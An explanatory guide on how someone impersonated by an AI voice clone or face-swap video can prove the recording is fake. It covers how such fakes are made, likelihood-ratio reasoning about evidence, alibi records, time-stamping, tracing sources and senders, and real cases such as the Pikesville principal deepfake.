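# Proving a recording is fake when you are the one being impersonated

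## What has to be proved, and to whom

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or audio recording that looks or sounds real but shows something that did not happen. The person impersonated may have to answer for words they never spoke. They may face a manager who has received a voice message, a court in which an opponent offers a video, or strangers who are sharing the recording on a platform. In such disputes, the proponent offers the recording as genuine, and the challenger, usually the impersonated person, says it is fake.

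### How an impersonation is made

A voice clone is synthetic speech generated from samples of a particular person's voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual steps. A speaker encoder first reduces a sample of the person's speech to a list of numbers that captures how the voice sounds. An acoustic model combines that list with a typed script and predicts how the script would sound in that voice, and a vocoder turns the prediction into sound. In voice conversion, a related technique, an impostor speaks instead of typing a script, and the software keeps the words but replaces the voice, though it does not reliably reproduce the target's accent.

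A voice can be cloned from a very short sample. The freely downloadable model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) can work from three seconds of speech, and Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2* works from ten to sixty. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released a cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). Cloning is also cheap. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary, and the man who made the audio was paid $150, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). "There are hardly any recordings of me" is therefore a poor defense, since a voicemail greeting is long enough to clone a voice.

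A face swap needs a video of somebody else, who supplies the body, the movements and the room. The software gives that person the target's face. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a method for film effects, takes the new identity from a set of photographs and keeps the expression, lighting, pose and scene of the original image. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026) starts from a source image and extends video swaps to live streams. The system in *UniSwap* (2026) replaces the face and voice in a talking video together, using one picture and one voice clip. It can run for about an hour at 13.6 frames a second, roughly half the frame rate of ordinary video, on a single data-center chip.

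Fully generated video has no performer. From one image and a short audio clip, the model in *ID-LoRA* (2026) produces new footage of a person, with their face and voice, in settings where they were never filmed. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) needed only one extra layer and a fairly short round of training to make an existing text-to-video model produce speech in a given person's voice. Speaker-recognition software rated the result closer to the real speakers than the output of five dedicated cloning systems. Someone trying to rebut a face swap may be able to find the real video of another person that it was made from, but for a fully generated clip there may be nothing to find except a photograph and a few seconds of sound.

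Older forms of editing start from a genuine recording of the right person. Splicing cuts out words and joins them in a new order, and slowing a clip can make a sober speaker sound drunk. Neither needs AI, so neither is necessarily a deepfake. Someone who answers a spliced recording with "that's AI" is wrong, and will lose credibility when the real speech surfaces. The complete original rebuts a splice by showing the words in their proper order, but a voice clone has no such original. A clone also lacks the joins that can reveal a splice. Early speech synthesis stitched recorded fragments together, often audibly, as Sun and colleagues note, whereas current models generate the sound afresh.

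### Three audiences

An employer or the public usually decides first, often within hours or days and without a fixed procedure. A manager mostly wants to know whether it is safe to keep trusting the person. No rule assigns the burden of proof, so in practice it falls on the person being impersonated, who has to give others a reason for doubt before they make up their minds. Most private employers in the United States may dismiss a worker without proving misconduct, and conclusive proof that arrives a month later may come too late to help. Quick evidence that a layperson can follow is therefore more useful here than it would be in court.

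Courts take months or years, and the first burden falls on the party offering the recording. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* explains that this party has traditionally had to supply outside proof that the exhibit is what they say it is. Lawyers call this step authentication, and the standard for it is low in US courts. Once the party offering the recording has met that standard, the challenger needs concrete evidence against it. Courts then decide most civil disputes by what is more likely than not. If the impersonated person is the one who sues, they must prove that the recording is fake.

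*Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) separates exhibits that everyone knows are AI-made from suspected deepfakes. An impersonated person is disputing the second kind, probably before a judge who has never handled such a dispute. Starling Lab (2026) reports that 98% of the more than 900 US federal judges who answered a survey sent out in January 2026 had never faced a deepfake challenge. A court will at least wait for an expert's analysis, which an employer rarely does. But the analysis can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*, and many people cannot afford it.

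A platform decides a narrower question, whether the post breaks one of its rules. Moderators seldom investigate what actually happened. The person who reports the post has to make the case, typically through a form with little room for argument, and the answer may take hours or weeks. A successful report may not help elsewhere. For example, a platform may remove a video because it shows someone naked without their consent, which doesn't establish for an employer whether the video is genuine.

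### Why a negative is hard to prove

One good trace can prove that a conversation took place, but to prove that it never did, a person would have to account for every moment at which it could have, and nobody keeps records that complete. Missing traces help only to the extent that the event would have left some. The absence of any invitation, minutes or attendance list is significant evidence against a recording that supposedly comes from a formal board meeting, but it means almost nothing if the recording supposedly captures a remark in a corridor.

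A specific claim is easier to disprove than a vague one. "She said this at some point" is almost impossible to disprove, but "She said this in the Chicago office on the afternoon of March 3" can be disproved by proving that she spent that afternoon in Denver, which records can show. The challenger should therefore first ask who made the recording, when, where and on what device. If the person relying on the recording cannot or will not answer, their case for it is weaker. Unfortunately, an undated voice message with no background sound and no named recorder gives the challenger the least to work with and is also among the easiest recordings to fake.

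Both sides also need to be arguing about the same file, which they can check with a hash. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from the file's contents; the widely used SHA-256 formula gives 64 characters. The same file always yields the same string, and changing even one bit yields a different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file to match a given SHA-256 hash. Someone who computes the hash on the day the recording arrives and emails it to a lawyer can later show that the file in evidence is the one they received.

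A hash doesn't show whether a recording's content is true, since a fake has a hash too. Different hashes don't show that somebody tampered with the recording either, because messaging apps often compress forwarded recordings, which changes the hash but leaves the clip sounding the same. That is one reason to press for the native file, the one the recording device first saved.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a fair judge

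The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the recording is fake, divided by the probability of seeing it if the recording is genuine. A ratio above 1 favors the challenger and a ratio below 1 favors the proponent. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 is worthless, however striking it may be. The judge begins with prior odds, the probability that the recording is fake divided by the probability that it is genuine, and updates them by multiplication:

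posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented case, a manager hears a voice message in which an employee, Dana, insults a client, and puts the chance that it is fake at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Dana then produces a hotel door log showing that her key card opened a room in another city at the stated time. She would have such a log in 60 of 100 cases if the recording were fake, and in 5 of 100 if it were genuine, since a colleague might have borrowed the card. The likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12. Multiplying the original odds by 12 gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, which is a 75% probability that the recording is fake. Real numbers are never this exact, but even a rough guess makes the manager consider how often Dana would have the log if she had left the message.

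The ratios for several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if the pieces are independent. This means that knowing one would not change the probability of another, whether the recording is fake or genuine. Suppose Dana adds an expense report that her company's software filled in automatically from the hotel's records. The report would exist whenever the hotel record did, so its ratio, given the hotel log, is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. A taxi driver who remembers her could change the odds, because the driver's memory does not depend on the hotel's records.

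The same arithmetic shows why a bare denial is weak evidence. If innocent people deny a recording 99 times in 100 and guilty people 90 times in 100, innocent people are only 1.1 times as likely to deny it. Guilty people can benefit from falsely calling a recording a deepfake, and this benefit is known as the liar's dividend. *Deepfakes in Court* identifies two possibilities that a court has to confront, a fake that passes as real and a genuine item that someone alleges is fabricated. A fair judge who guards against both will want more than the challenger's word.

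### What looking and listening are worth

Experiments give little support to the common belief that people can hear whether a voice is cloned. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each and played the clones, mixed with real recordings, to 50 British listeners. The listeners judged 42% of the clones and 38% of the real voices to be AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. A listener's verdict of "AI" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which makes it no stronger as evidence than the denial above. It would raise Dana's manager's estimate that the recording is fake from 20% to 22%. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which may have taken away some clues, but they collected their data in October 2024, and cloning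 has since improved.

The 300 listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues did better, spotting 61% of clones and wrongly calling 33% of real voices AI. The resulting ratio of 1.9 is useful but would still leave the manager at 32%. Dana can't multiply it by asking ten colleagues, because all ten would be reacting to the same features of the same clip.

"It doesn't sound like her" is a different judgment, and it is also weak evidence that a recording is fake. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. Listeners said yes in 59% of responses when a clone was paired with a real recording, and in only 69% when both recordings were real and of the same person. So they answered "different" only about 1.3 times as often for a clone as for a real recording. In most trials the listener did not identify the speaker, and earlier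 research suggests that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake one speaker for two. The opinion of a spouse or close colleague may therefore deserve somewhat more weight, though these figures cannot show how much.

A high score from software that measures vocal similarity does not prove that the proponent's recording is genuine either. A "voice match" shows that a recording resembles someone's voice, and clones are built to do that. Clark and colleagues scored their clones against reference clips of the target speakers, and the clones averaged 81 out of 100, while genuine second recordings of the same speakers averaged 74. They had tuned the model partly against the same scoring software, but its clones already averaged 80 before the tuning.

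People who judge by ear tend to rely on pauses, filler words and emotion. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote the same "ums" and hesitations into scam scripts for human and AI voices, and their listeners were right 37.5% of the time. With only 22 listeners and 16 clips, none of them clones of real people, the exact figure means little, but it is clear enough that the cues did not work. Brief training does not seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains began to respond differently to AI voices after a short course, but the listeners got no better at telling them from human ones.

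Legal training gave no advantage in spotting AI-generated material in a study by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). The study asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. Their accuracy was at chance for images and audio, below chance for video and text, and slightly but significantly below chance overall. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

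The below-chance average is precise for those 28 items because so many people took part, but a different 28 might well have put it somewhat above chance, so the result doesn't mean a judge should simply believe the opposite of what they see. The direction of the errors is more useful. Participants were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine, and too ready to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated.

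Someone impersonated with a cloned voice or a generated photograph should expect people to believe it. Someone impersonated in a fake video may find that people doubt it more than they expected, but people may also doubt their real evidence. If Dana answers the voice message with real security footage of herself in the hotel lobby, or with real text messages from that afternoon, the Wang, Cerrone and Sevier results suggest that people may wrongly take those for fakes. She will need someone else, such as the hotel or the phone company, to confirm where the footage or messages came from.

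## Personal records that contradict the recording

An alibi is evidence that a person was somewhere else when an event supposedly happened. It can rebut a deepfake without an expert having to examine the file, and a manager can follow it in minutes. But the evidence has to concern the particular recording in dispute. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes an Iowa criminal case in which the defense pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video at issue. The state's supreme court upheld the decision to admit the video.

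### Listing what would have to be true

The challenger starts by writing down everything that would have to be true if the recording were genuine, and then looks for a record that conflicts with each item. In an invented example, the employer of a sales director named Ruth receives a 40-second video. It appears to show her in a meeting room at the Chicago office, telling two colleagues to hide a product defect from a client. A screen on the wall behind her reads 3:10 p.m., March 3. Her list might look like this:

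| If the video is genuine | Records that could conflict | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth was in Chicago at 3:10 p.m. on March 3 | Boarding record, card payment, phone location | Airline, bank, phone company |
| She had entered the office | Badge log, lobby camera | Employer, building owner |
| Two colleagues were with her | Their calendars, messages and testimony | The colleagues, employer |
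| The company already knew of the defect | Test reports, emails | Employer |
| She was wearing a gray jacket | Photographs other people took that day | Friends, clients |
| Somebody was filming from the doorway | Corridor camera, room booking | Building owner, employer |

The defect may be the most useful item. If engineers discovered it on March 9, nobody could have talked about hiding it on March 3, wherever Ruth was. Clothing is usually weaker evidence, because few people can prove what they wore on a given afternoon. If the video may be a face swap, clothing is still worth checking, because the clothes and the room in a face swap come from footage of somebody else.

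A caption can also contain a checkable detail. In January 2026, days after the capture of Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro, a Facebook post shared "leaked" audio of President Trump shouting at advisers about Venezuela and the Epstein files. PolitiFact matched the fake part to a TikTok video from November 18, 2025, weeks before the capture. An older copy shows that the recording wasn't made on the occasion the caption suggests, but it could still be a genuine recording from an earlier one, so other evidence is needed to prove it fake.

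### Pinning down the date

Suppose Ruth spent March 3 with a client in Denver, and has a boarding record, a restaurant payment and the client's word to support this. She travels on one working day in five, so if someone faked the video without knowing her schedule, she would have records like these in 200 of 1,000 cases. If the video is genuine and the date is right, she might have them in 1 of 1,000, since the client would have to be lying and someone else would have to have used her ticket and card. The likelihood ratio is therefore 200. An employer who first put the chance of a fake at 20% should now put it at 98%.

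The proponent can reply that the date on the screen was wrong and the conversation took place on March 4. If one genuine recording in 20 carries a wrong date, and Ruth was traveling on a fifth of those wrong dates, she would have such records for about 11 in 1,000 genuine recordings. The ratio then falls to about 18, and the alibi loses most of its force. The result is still strong, because the employer ends up 82% confident that the recording is fake.

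Ruth should therefore ask the proponent to commit to a date, time and place in writing before she says where she was. Answering does not disadvantage an honest proponent. If the proponent changes the date only after Ruth gives her alibi, the new date deserves less trust than one given at the start, and she can test it in the same way.

### Which records carry weight

A calendar entry is almost no use as evidence by itself, because Ruth could have typed it last night whether or not the video was genuine. Her own records are more useful for finding records that other people hold. For example, a calendar entry for a lunch can lead her to the restaurant, which has a payment record and perhaps footage from a camera over the door. She cannot easily alter those, and the restaurant has no reason to falsify them for her.

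Many third-party records track a device or a card, not a person. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) points out that phone location data places a device in a general area, though its owner may not have been there. Phone-tower data can distinguish Chicago from Denver, but it often cannot distinguish an office from the café next door. A spouse could have made a card payment. A badge log with no entry for Ruth is weaker evidence of her absence than it looks, since people follow one another through open doors. Device records need to be combined with evidence that places the person there, such as hotel camera footage or a client who remembers the meal. The client's account is stronger if they gave it before hearing what the dispute was about.

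Sometimes the person was at the event shown, and only their words or actions are fake. Records of their whereabouts can't disprove the recording in that case, and the best evidence is another recording of the same event. In June 2026, an AI video appeared to show two cricket captains, Kaur and Sana, fighting during the T20 World Cup. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, checked the match broadcast and found no such altercation, according to its *Deepfake Tracker*. The broadcast is strong evidence because it would almost certainly have shown a fight between the captains on the field. It would be much weaker evidence against a claim that they quarrelled in a corridor afterwards.

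Publishing the genuine version early also helps. In 2018 Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tore up a shooting target in a video for Teen Vogue. Someone altered an image from it so that she appeared to be tearing up the US Constitution. Many people believed the fake, but Chesney and Citron note that it was quick to expose because the real image was already circulating widely and was available at its source.

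Other camera angles can clear a person even when the recording is genuine. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida teacher accused of hitting a child cleared of wrongdoing* describes a clip that appeared to show an elementary school teacher hitting a pupil on the head. An officer judged from several angles that it was not a battery, and the pupil told investigators that the teacher had never hit him. The school had removed her from her classroom before she was cleared.

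Footage from an interested party needs more care. When a woman's phone video of her arrest spread online in 2026, police in Hurst, Texas, released body-camera video from three officers and said hers was edited, according to CBS News' *Hurst police release bodycam video, say viral arrest video was edited*. The department was defending its officers against an allegation of excessive force. An outsider would want the complete files from both sides, and so would anyone judging Ruth's own recording of a meeting fairly.

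### Forged alibis

Computer activity can also serve as an alibi. *The Forensic Analysis of a False Digital Alibi* (Epifani, De Santis and colleagues, 2012) describes a digital alibi as a set of local and online activities carried out through a device, such as editing a document or posting on a website. However, a program can do these things while the owner is out, which weakens the alibi.

Castiglione, Cattaneo and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Production of Predetermined Digital Evidence*, wrote a script for Windows 7 that imitated an ordinary user and left the traces its owner wanted. Such a script can also leave unwanted traces, including remnants of its own files and entries in system logs, and their method covers how to deal with these. They found that forensic analysis of the computer was not enough to reveal the forgery, and concluded that a verdict should not rest on digital evidence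 alone. *Towards Fully Automated Digital Alibis with Social Interaction* extends the idea to email and instant messaging, with a chatbot writing the replies. AI agents that can operate a computer now make this kind of forgery easier than it was with the older software used in these experiments.

The emails such a program sends appear in the email company's logs, which are genuine. Third-party storage therefore protects against later edits to a record, but does little to protect against activity staged in advance.

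A murder case in Northern Ireland shows how other records can contradict a prerecorded video passed off as live. According to the judge's sentencing remarks in *The King v Stephen McCullagh* (Kinney, 2026), McCullagh recorded a six-hour gaming video on the night of December 14, 2022. He told friends that he would stream on December 18. That evening, YouTube showed the old video as a live broadcast while he traveled to his girlfriend's home and killed her. He then gave the police the stream as his alibi. But cameras had recorded a man traveling by bus from near McCullagh's house to hers and returning by taxi. The taxi driver had dropped his passenger at McCullagh's address. McCullagh's phone, inactive throughout the stream, became active again at 11:16 p.m., three minutes after the taxi arrived.

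Evidence from his computer also undermined his alibi. According to The Journal's *YouTube livestream was recorded four days previously and ‘peddled as alibi’*, a police analyst testified that the video file dated from December 14 and 15, that the streaming software showed no user activity from 6 p.m. until just after midnight on the night of the murder, and that someone had deleted the file soon afterwards. Forensic analysis sometimes catches a staged alibi, at least when the person staging it has been less careful than Castiglione and colleagues were.

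How much this should worry Ruth's employer depends on what the recording shows. McCullagh had days to prepare because he was planning a crime. Someone who makes a careless remark in a meeting, unaware that a colleague is filming, would have had no reason to arrange an alibi beforehand. For unplanned remarks, the main risk is that the person altered their records after the accusation, which third-party storage guards against well.

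### Saving the records and fixing their date

Camera footage of a person is often among the first records to disappear. Shops, hotels and office buildings commonly record over theirs within days or weeks. Disappearing messages may last only hours, and a phone may delete its location history after a few months, depending on its settings. Phone companies keep call records for longer, though the period varies, and banks usually keep payment records for years. Ruth should therefore write to the hotel and the restaurant about their footage before she downloads her bank statements.

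The letter should name the camera's location, the date and a short time window, and ask the business to preserve the footage even if it won't release it yet. Many businesses refuse to give footage to a private person but will hold it for a court order. In the UK and the European Union, data protection law generally lets people request footage of themselves. Asking is free, but forcing a US company to produce a record usually takes a subpoena, which means a lawsuit and probably a lawyer. For disputes about calls, BCSTH, an association of women's shelters in British Columbia, advises saving logs that show the number, date and time, along with whatever the voicemail provider displays.

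Once Ruth has a file, a trusted timestamp can prove that it existed by a certain time. Her software computes the file's hash and sends only the hash to a time-stamping authority, so the authority never sees the file. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together with a secret key, and returns the result as a token. Anyone who later receives the file can compute its hash again, compare it with the one in the token, and check the signature with the authority's public key. Some authorities charge nothing. EU law presumes that the date and time on timestamps from approved providers are accurate.

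Like the hash, the token does not prove that the file's contents are true, so the timestamp's date matters a great deal. A timestamp from the week before the video surfaced shows that Ruth did not write the diary entry in response to it. If she timestamped the entry the day after, she can show only that she has not changed it since.

A timestamp also gives only the latest date on which a file could have been created. Showing that a recording is no older than it seems requires something in it that nobody could have known earlier. McCullagh mentioned the time repeatedly in his video, but this proved nothing because he could have planned those remarks in advance. A reply to a question that a viewer had just typed would have been much harder to prepare.

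### Cases in which records cleared someone

Prosecutors in Minnesota charged David Gherity, a suspended lawyer, with setting his sleeping girlfriend on fire. He said he was working at a landscaping and snow-removal company in St. Paul at the time. Time-stamped videos supported him, and the prosecutors dropped the charges after checking his alibi, as ABA Journal's *Alibi exonerates ex-lawyer accused of setting his girlfriend on fire* reports. The videos were strong evidence because they showed him, not just his phone.

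Records that place a person elsewhere don't always clear them quickly. New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after facial-recognition software matched him to a blurry camera image. Phone-tower records placed him in another part of the city at the time, but he spent more than two days in jail and faced charges until July, according to ZME Science's *NYC man was jailed for days because of a blurry CCTV image*. Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent months in jail after a Florida sheriff's office used similar software to connect him to a stolen car. He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children before prosecutors dropped the case, WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports. His attorney says records showed that he was at work hundreds of miles away, according to the San Antonio Observer's *Florida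 Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man*.

None of these cases involved a deepfake. In Williams's and Richardson's, the footage was real and the police had the wrong man. An alibi is useful against a deepfake for the same reason, since it shows that the person on the screen cannot be the person accused. The delays show that having a good record is not enough, because someone with the power to end the case has to receive it and look at it.

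### A voice clip with no date and no setting

In a second invented case, Owen's manager receives an anonymous email containing a four-second clip of what sounds like Owen's voice saying, "Just sign it. The auditors never read these." The clip has no background noise and no other speaker.

If Owen's clip is genuine, it implies only that there were auditors, that there was something to sign, and that he once spoke to somebody about it. Unless his company has never had an audit, none of that conflicts with any record. Three years of phone locations and card payments would look the same whether or not he said those eight words during that time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a manager who began at 20% should stay there.

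Owen can use his records only if he learns where the clip supposedly came from, so he has to ask the sender. Suppose the sender replies that Owen left it as a voicemail, from his own number, at 9:14 on a Tuesday morning. Owen can check that claim against his phone company's list of his outgoing calls. Scammers can make any number appear on a recipient's screen, but a call faked this way leaves no outgoing entry on the real owner's account. A screenshot of the voicemail would not prove that Owen left it, because some apps can fabricate whole text or voicemail threads, as a guest on the Been There Got Out Podcast warns. If the sender doesn't reply, Owen has to rely on other methods, such as tracing the clip or comparing it with verified recordings of his speech.

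### Life logs

Only a record of nearly everything Owen had ever said could contradict that clip. Chesney and Citron predicted in 2019 that companies would sell something close to this, called "immutable life logs". Wearable devices would continuously record a customer's location and surroundings, and perhaps their conversations. The company would store the data in a form that nobody could alter undetected, and certify an alibi when a fake appeared. It would also need arrangements with the major platforms, since an alibi does little good after millions of people have seen the fake. Chesney and Citron expected the first customers to be politicians, celebrities and others whose living depends on their reputation.

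They also noted that some US states make it a crime to record a conversation unless everyone in it consents, so providers might leave out audio. A log without audio would help Ruth but not Owen.

Products available in 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the idea. OurFamilyWizard, a messaging app that courts order some separated parents to use, time-stamps every message and prevents either parent from secretly editing or deleting one. It is a good record, but only of what two people wrote to each other in the app. Police body cameras record far more, but only while an officer has one running. Microsoft's Recall feature saves regular snapshots of a Windows user's screen, and Bee, a wearable device whose maker Amazon agreed to buy in 2025, listens to daily conversations and summarizes them. Both were built as memory aids, and their users can delete what they like, so the absence of a remark is weak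 evidence that the user never said it.

Chesney and Citron did not recommend life logs. They warned that people who refused to wear the devices would still lose much of their privacy, because nearby devices would record them. The company holding this extraordinary database would be tempted to sell access to it. Police would want access too, although *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision on phone-location records, suggests they would need a warrant. Employers might require staff to wear the devices, both to protect them and to catch misconduct. In a 2018 Jotwell review of the article, Eichensehr adds that hackers would have good reason to attack the logs, including by altering them. An impersonator who could alter a victim's log could remove the victim's alibi.

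The most direct worry for an innocent person is that refusing to keep a log would itself become suspicious. Chesney and Citron take this worry from Peppet's *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), which illustrates it with sellers of oranges in closed crates. Each crate holds at most 100 oranges, and a buyer can count them after delivery and penalize a lie. A seller with 100 says so to get the full price. Buyers then assume that any silent seller has 99 or fewer, so the seller with 99 speaks up as well. The same reasoning continues down to the seller with one, so all the sellers disclose even though nobody forces them to.

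A seller who won't say how many oranges are in a box is hiding a low number, but a person may have no life log simply because they dislike being recorded. How much a missing log should count against them depends on how many innocent people could produce one. Suppose a guilty person never produces a log that clears them. If only 2% of innocent people could produce one, having none multiplies the odds that the clip is fake by 0.98, and a fair manager would ignore it. If 90% could, it multiplies the odds by 0.1, and a manager who thought there was a 20% chance that the clip was fake would lower that to about 2%. That calculation would be correct, but one innocent person in ten would still suffer for having valued their privacy.

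Courts already draw conclusions from some kinds of silence. eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic* (2026) reports a case in which a man named Burnley declined to deny under oath that he was the voice on a recorded call to his neighbor's employer, and the court counted this against him. That inference is fairly safe because an honest denial is little burden to an innocent person. Keeping a life log is a far greater burden, so not having one is much weaker evidence of guilt. Peppet considers rules that would bar people from asking for such information, disclosing it or using it. A ban on use could let Ruth offer a log in her own defense while forbidding Owen's manager to hold the lack of one against him, though no rule can easily control what a manager privately concludes.

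## Tracing the recording to its source material and its maker

Owen cannot use his own records to contradict his four-second clip, but he can search for the genuine footage or speech that somebody used to make it and trace the copies back to whoever sent the first one.

### Finding the source footage

If Ruth's meeting-room video is a face swap, the original footage may still be online. She can look for it by submitting still frames from the video to several reverse image search services, such as Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex. These reduce each picture to numbers that describe its shapes, colors and textures, then return pictures with similar numbers. She should crop out her own face, since a forger would have replaced it, and search for the room, the jacket and the other people. She should also try mirror images, because flipping a video is an easy way to hide its origin.

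Suppose she finds a two-year-old training film in which an actress in a gray jacket makes the same gestures in the same room. A similar room alone would prove little, because many meeting rooms look alike. But if the two videos match frame by frame, including the folds in the jacket and the moment a colleague blinks, they cannot show separate events. A genuine recording almost never matches an older film this closely, so the likelihood ratio could be in the thousands.

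The proponent may reply that the video showing Ruth is the original, and that somebody put the actress's face on it to help Ruth. An upload date for the actress's video from before the alleged meeting answers this, provided the date comes from the hosting site and not from a caption. The actress can also confirm that she made the film, and the production company may have the camera files. A wider or longer version is weaker evidence of which video came first than it was when nobody could restore what a crop had removed, because AI tools can now invent plausible borders.

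Failing to find a source is only weak evidence that the video is genuine. If Ruth could expect to find the source of one fake in five, an unsuccessful search has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lowers her employer's estimate of the probability that the video is fake from 20% to 17%. If the video was fully generated, the most she can hope to find is the photograph it started from. If the opening frame reproduces Ruth's profile picture, with the same head angle and stray hair, she can show that a friend took that picture on another day.

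For audio, the challenger searches transcripts of their speeches, podcasts and recorded meetings for the same phrases. Nobody says a sentence twice with identical timing and pitch, so two recordings that line up exactly must share a source. Comparing a recording with its source can also reveal a change of speed. In 2019, a video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, sound drunk was slowed-down footage of a real event, and anyone could hear the difference by playing it alongside the original.

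A voice clone usually has no such match, but Owen should still list the people who have recordings of him. If he rarely speaks in public, the list may be short.

### From the first copy to a person

To trace how the clip spread, Owen asks everyone who shared it where and when they got it, and saves the earliest copy he can find. The first person to post a clip often didn't make it. This clip arrived in an anonymous email, and Gmail, for example, does not normally show recipients the sender's internet address, so he needs records that companies hold.

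| Record | Who holds it | What it can lead to | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Email company or platform | A name or recovery phone number | False name, prepaid phone |
| Internet address and time of use | Email company or platform | An internet provider | The user hid the address behind a relay service |
| Subscriber record | Internet provider | A household or business | Several people share the connection, or the provider has deleted its logs |
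| Generation log | Company that runs the voice or video tool | An account, a payment card, the script and the voice sample | Stolen card, or a tool that runs on the maker's own computer |

An IP address identifies a connection, not a person. Providers reassign addresses and may have many customers share one, so a request to a provider needs the exact time the address was used. Many providers delete their logs within about a year.

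Learning who sent the clip does not by itself show that it is fake, since someone who had secretly recorded Owen saying those words would also have reason to send the recording anonymously. Suppose the sender is a colleague with a grudge, and people with grudges send 80% of fakes and 40% of genuine leaks. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises Owen's manager's estimate that the clip is fake from 20% to only 33%. A log showing that the colleague typed Owen's eight words into a voice-cloning service the night before would be close to conclusive.

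### The Pikesville case

In December 2023, Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, was investigating a $1,916 payment that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had arranged for his own roommate. Eiswert had also talked to Darien about not renewing his contract. On January 16, 2024, someone used an anonymous Gmail account to send an audio file to three teachers, including Darien, according to Lake's *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language*. A voice like Eiswert's disparaged Black students and Jewish people in the recording.

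One of the teachers forwarded the file to a student she knew would spread it, and also sent it to news outlets and the NAACP, a civil rights organization. By January 17 it was circulating widely, including on an Instagram account with 261,000 followers. *Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats* (Banerji, 2024) reports that people shared it more than 27,000 times. The activist DeRay McKesson demanded Eiswert's firing in a post to his nearly one million followers on X, and conceded after the arrest that the clip had fooled him, according to TAG24's *Fake Maryland school principal racist audio stokes AI alarm*. The school system removed Eiswert from the school and put him on leave. He received threats, and police guarded his home.

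On the day the clip spread, Eiswert told detectives that it was an AI fake and that he suspected Darien. His union hired audio experts and arranged a polygraph test, which he passed. He later alleged in a lawsuit that the union had given the school system an expert analysis within 48 hours, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The superintendent maintained that the school system could not confirm whether the recording was authentic.

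Police subpoenaed Google for the Gmail account's records. The internet address used to create the account led to a relative of Darien's, and the recovery phone number led to Darien himself. According to The Banner, the teacher who had forwarded the file did not mention receiving it from Darien until police confronted her about his involvement. Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024) reports that police also found he had used the school network to access OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

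On April 25, 2024, police arrested Darien and announced that the recording was fake. Eiswert had waited 99 days since the clip went viral.

By then the tracing had closely tied Darien to the account that sent the clip. It had not shown that he made the clip, or even that the clip was fake, because a man with his grievance might also have leaked a real recording. The network searches added little, because many teachers were trying chatbots that winter and, although a chatbot could have written the script, neither company then offered the public a voice-cloning tool.

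Two outside experts provided the evidence that the recording was fake. Police wrote in the charging documents that Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver had found traces of AI-generated content, with background noise added afterwards, and that Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, had found several recordings spliced together. According to Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*, which describes a court hearing in January 2025, Grigoras's own report was more cautious. He wrote that the signal contained "no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools", and testified that the added noise could be covering such traces. He concluded that the clip was not an original recording, but could not say whether AI or a human editor had produced it. He had worked from copies posted online because nobody had given him the original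 file.

The difference matters because someone could in principle have spliced the clip together from offensive things Eiswert really said. The missing evidence was on Darien's phone, but police needed nine months to get into it and didn't have this evidence until well after the arrest. According to the prosecutors' statement of facts, reported in *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", opened an account on a cloning website, bought a subscription, and uploaded a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023. Eiswert could never have found that recording with a web search. The phone evidence also connected the fake to its maker, which no analysis of the sound alone could have done.

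On April 28, 2025, Darien entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanor count of disturbing school operations, which means he accepted that the prosecution had enough evidence to convict him but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. *Exdirector de Pikesville condenado a 20 años tras escándalo de deepfake 2026* (Colomine, 2026) describes the 20-year federal sentence he received in November 2026, which was for sexually exploiting minors online. Authorities had found evidence of those crimes while searching his phone and other devices, according to Newsday.

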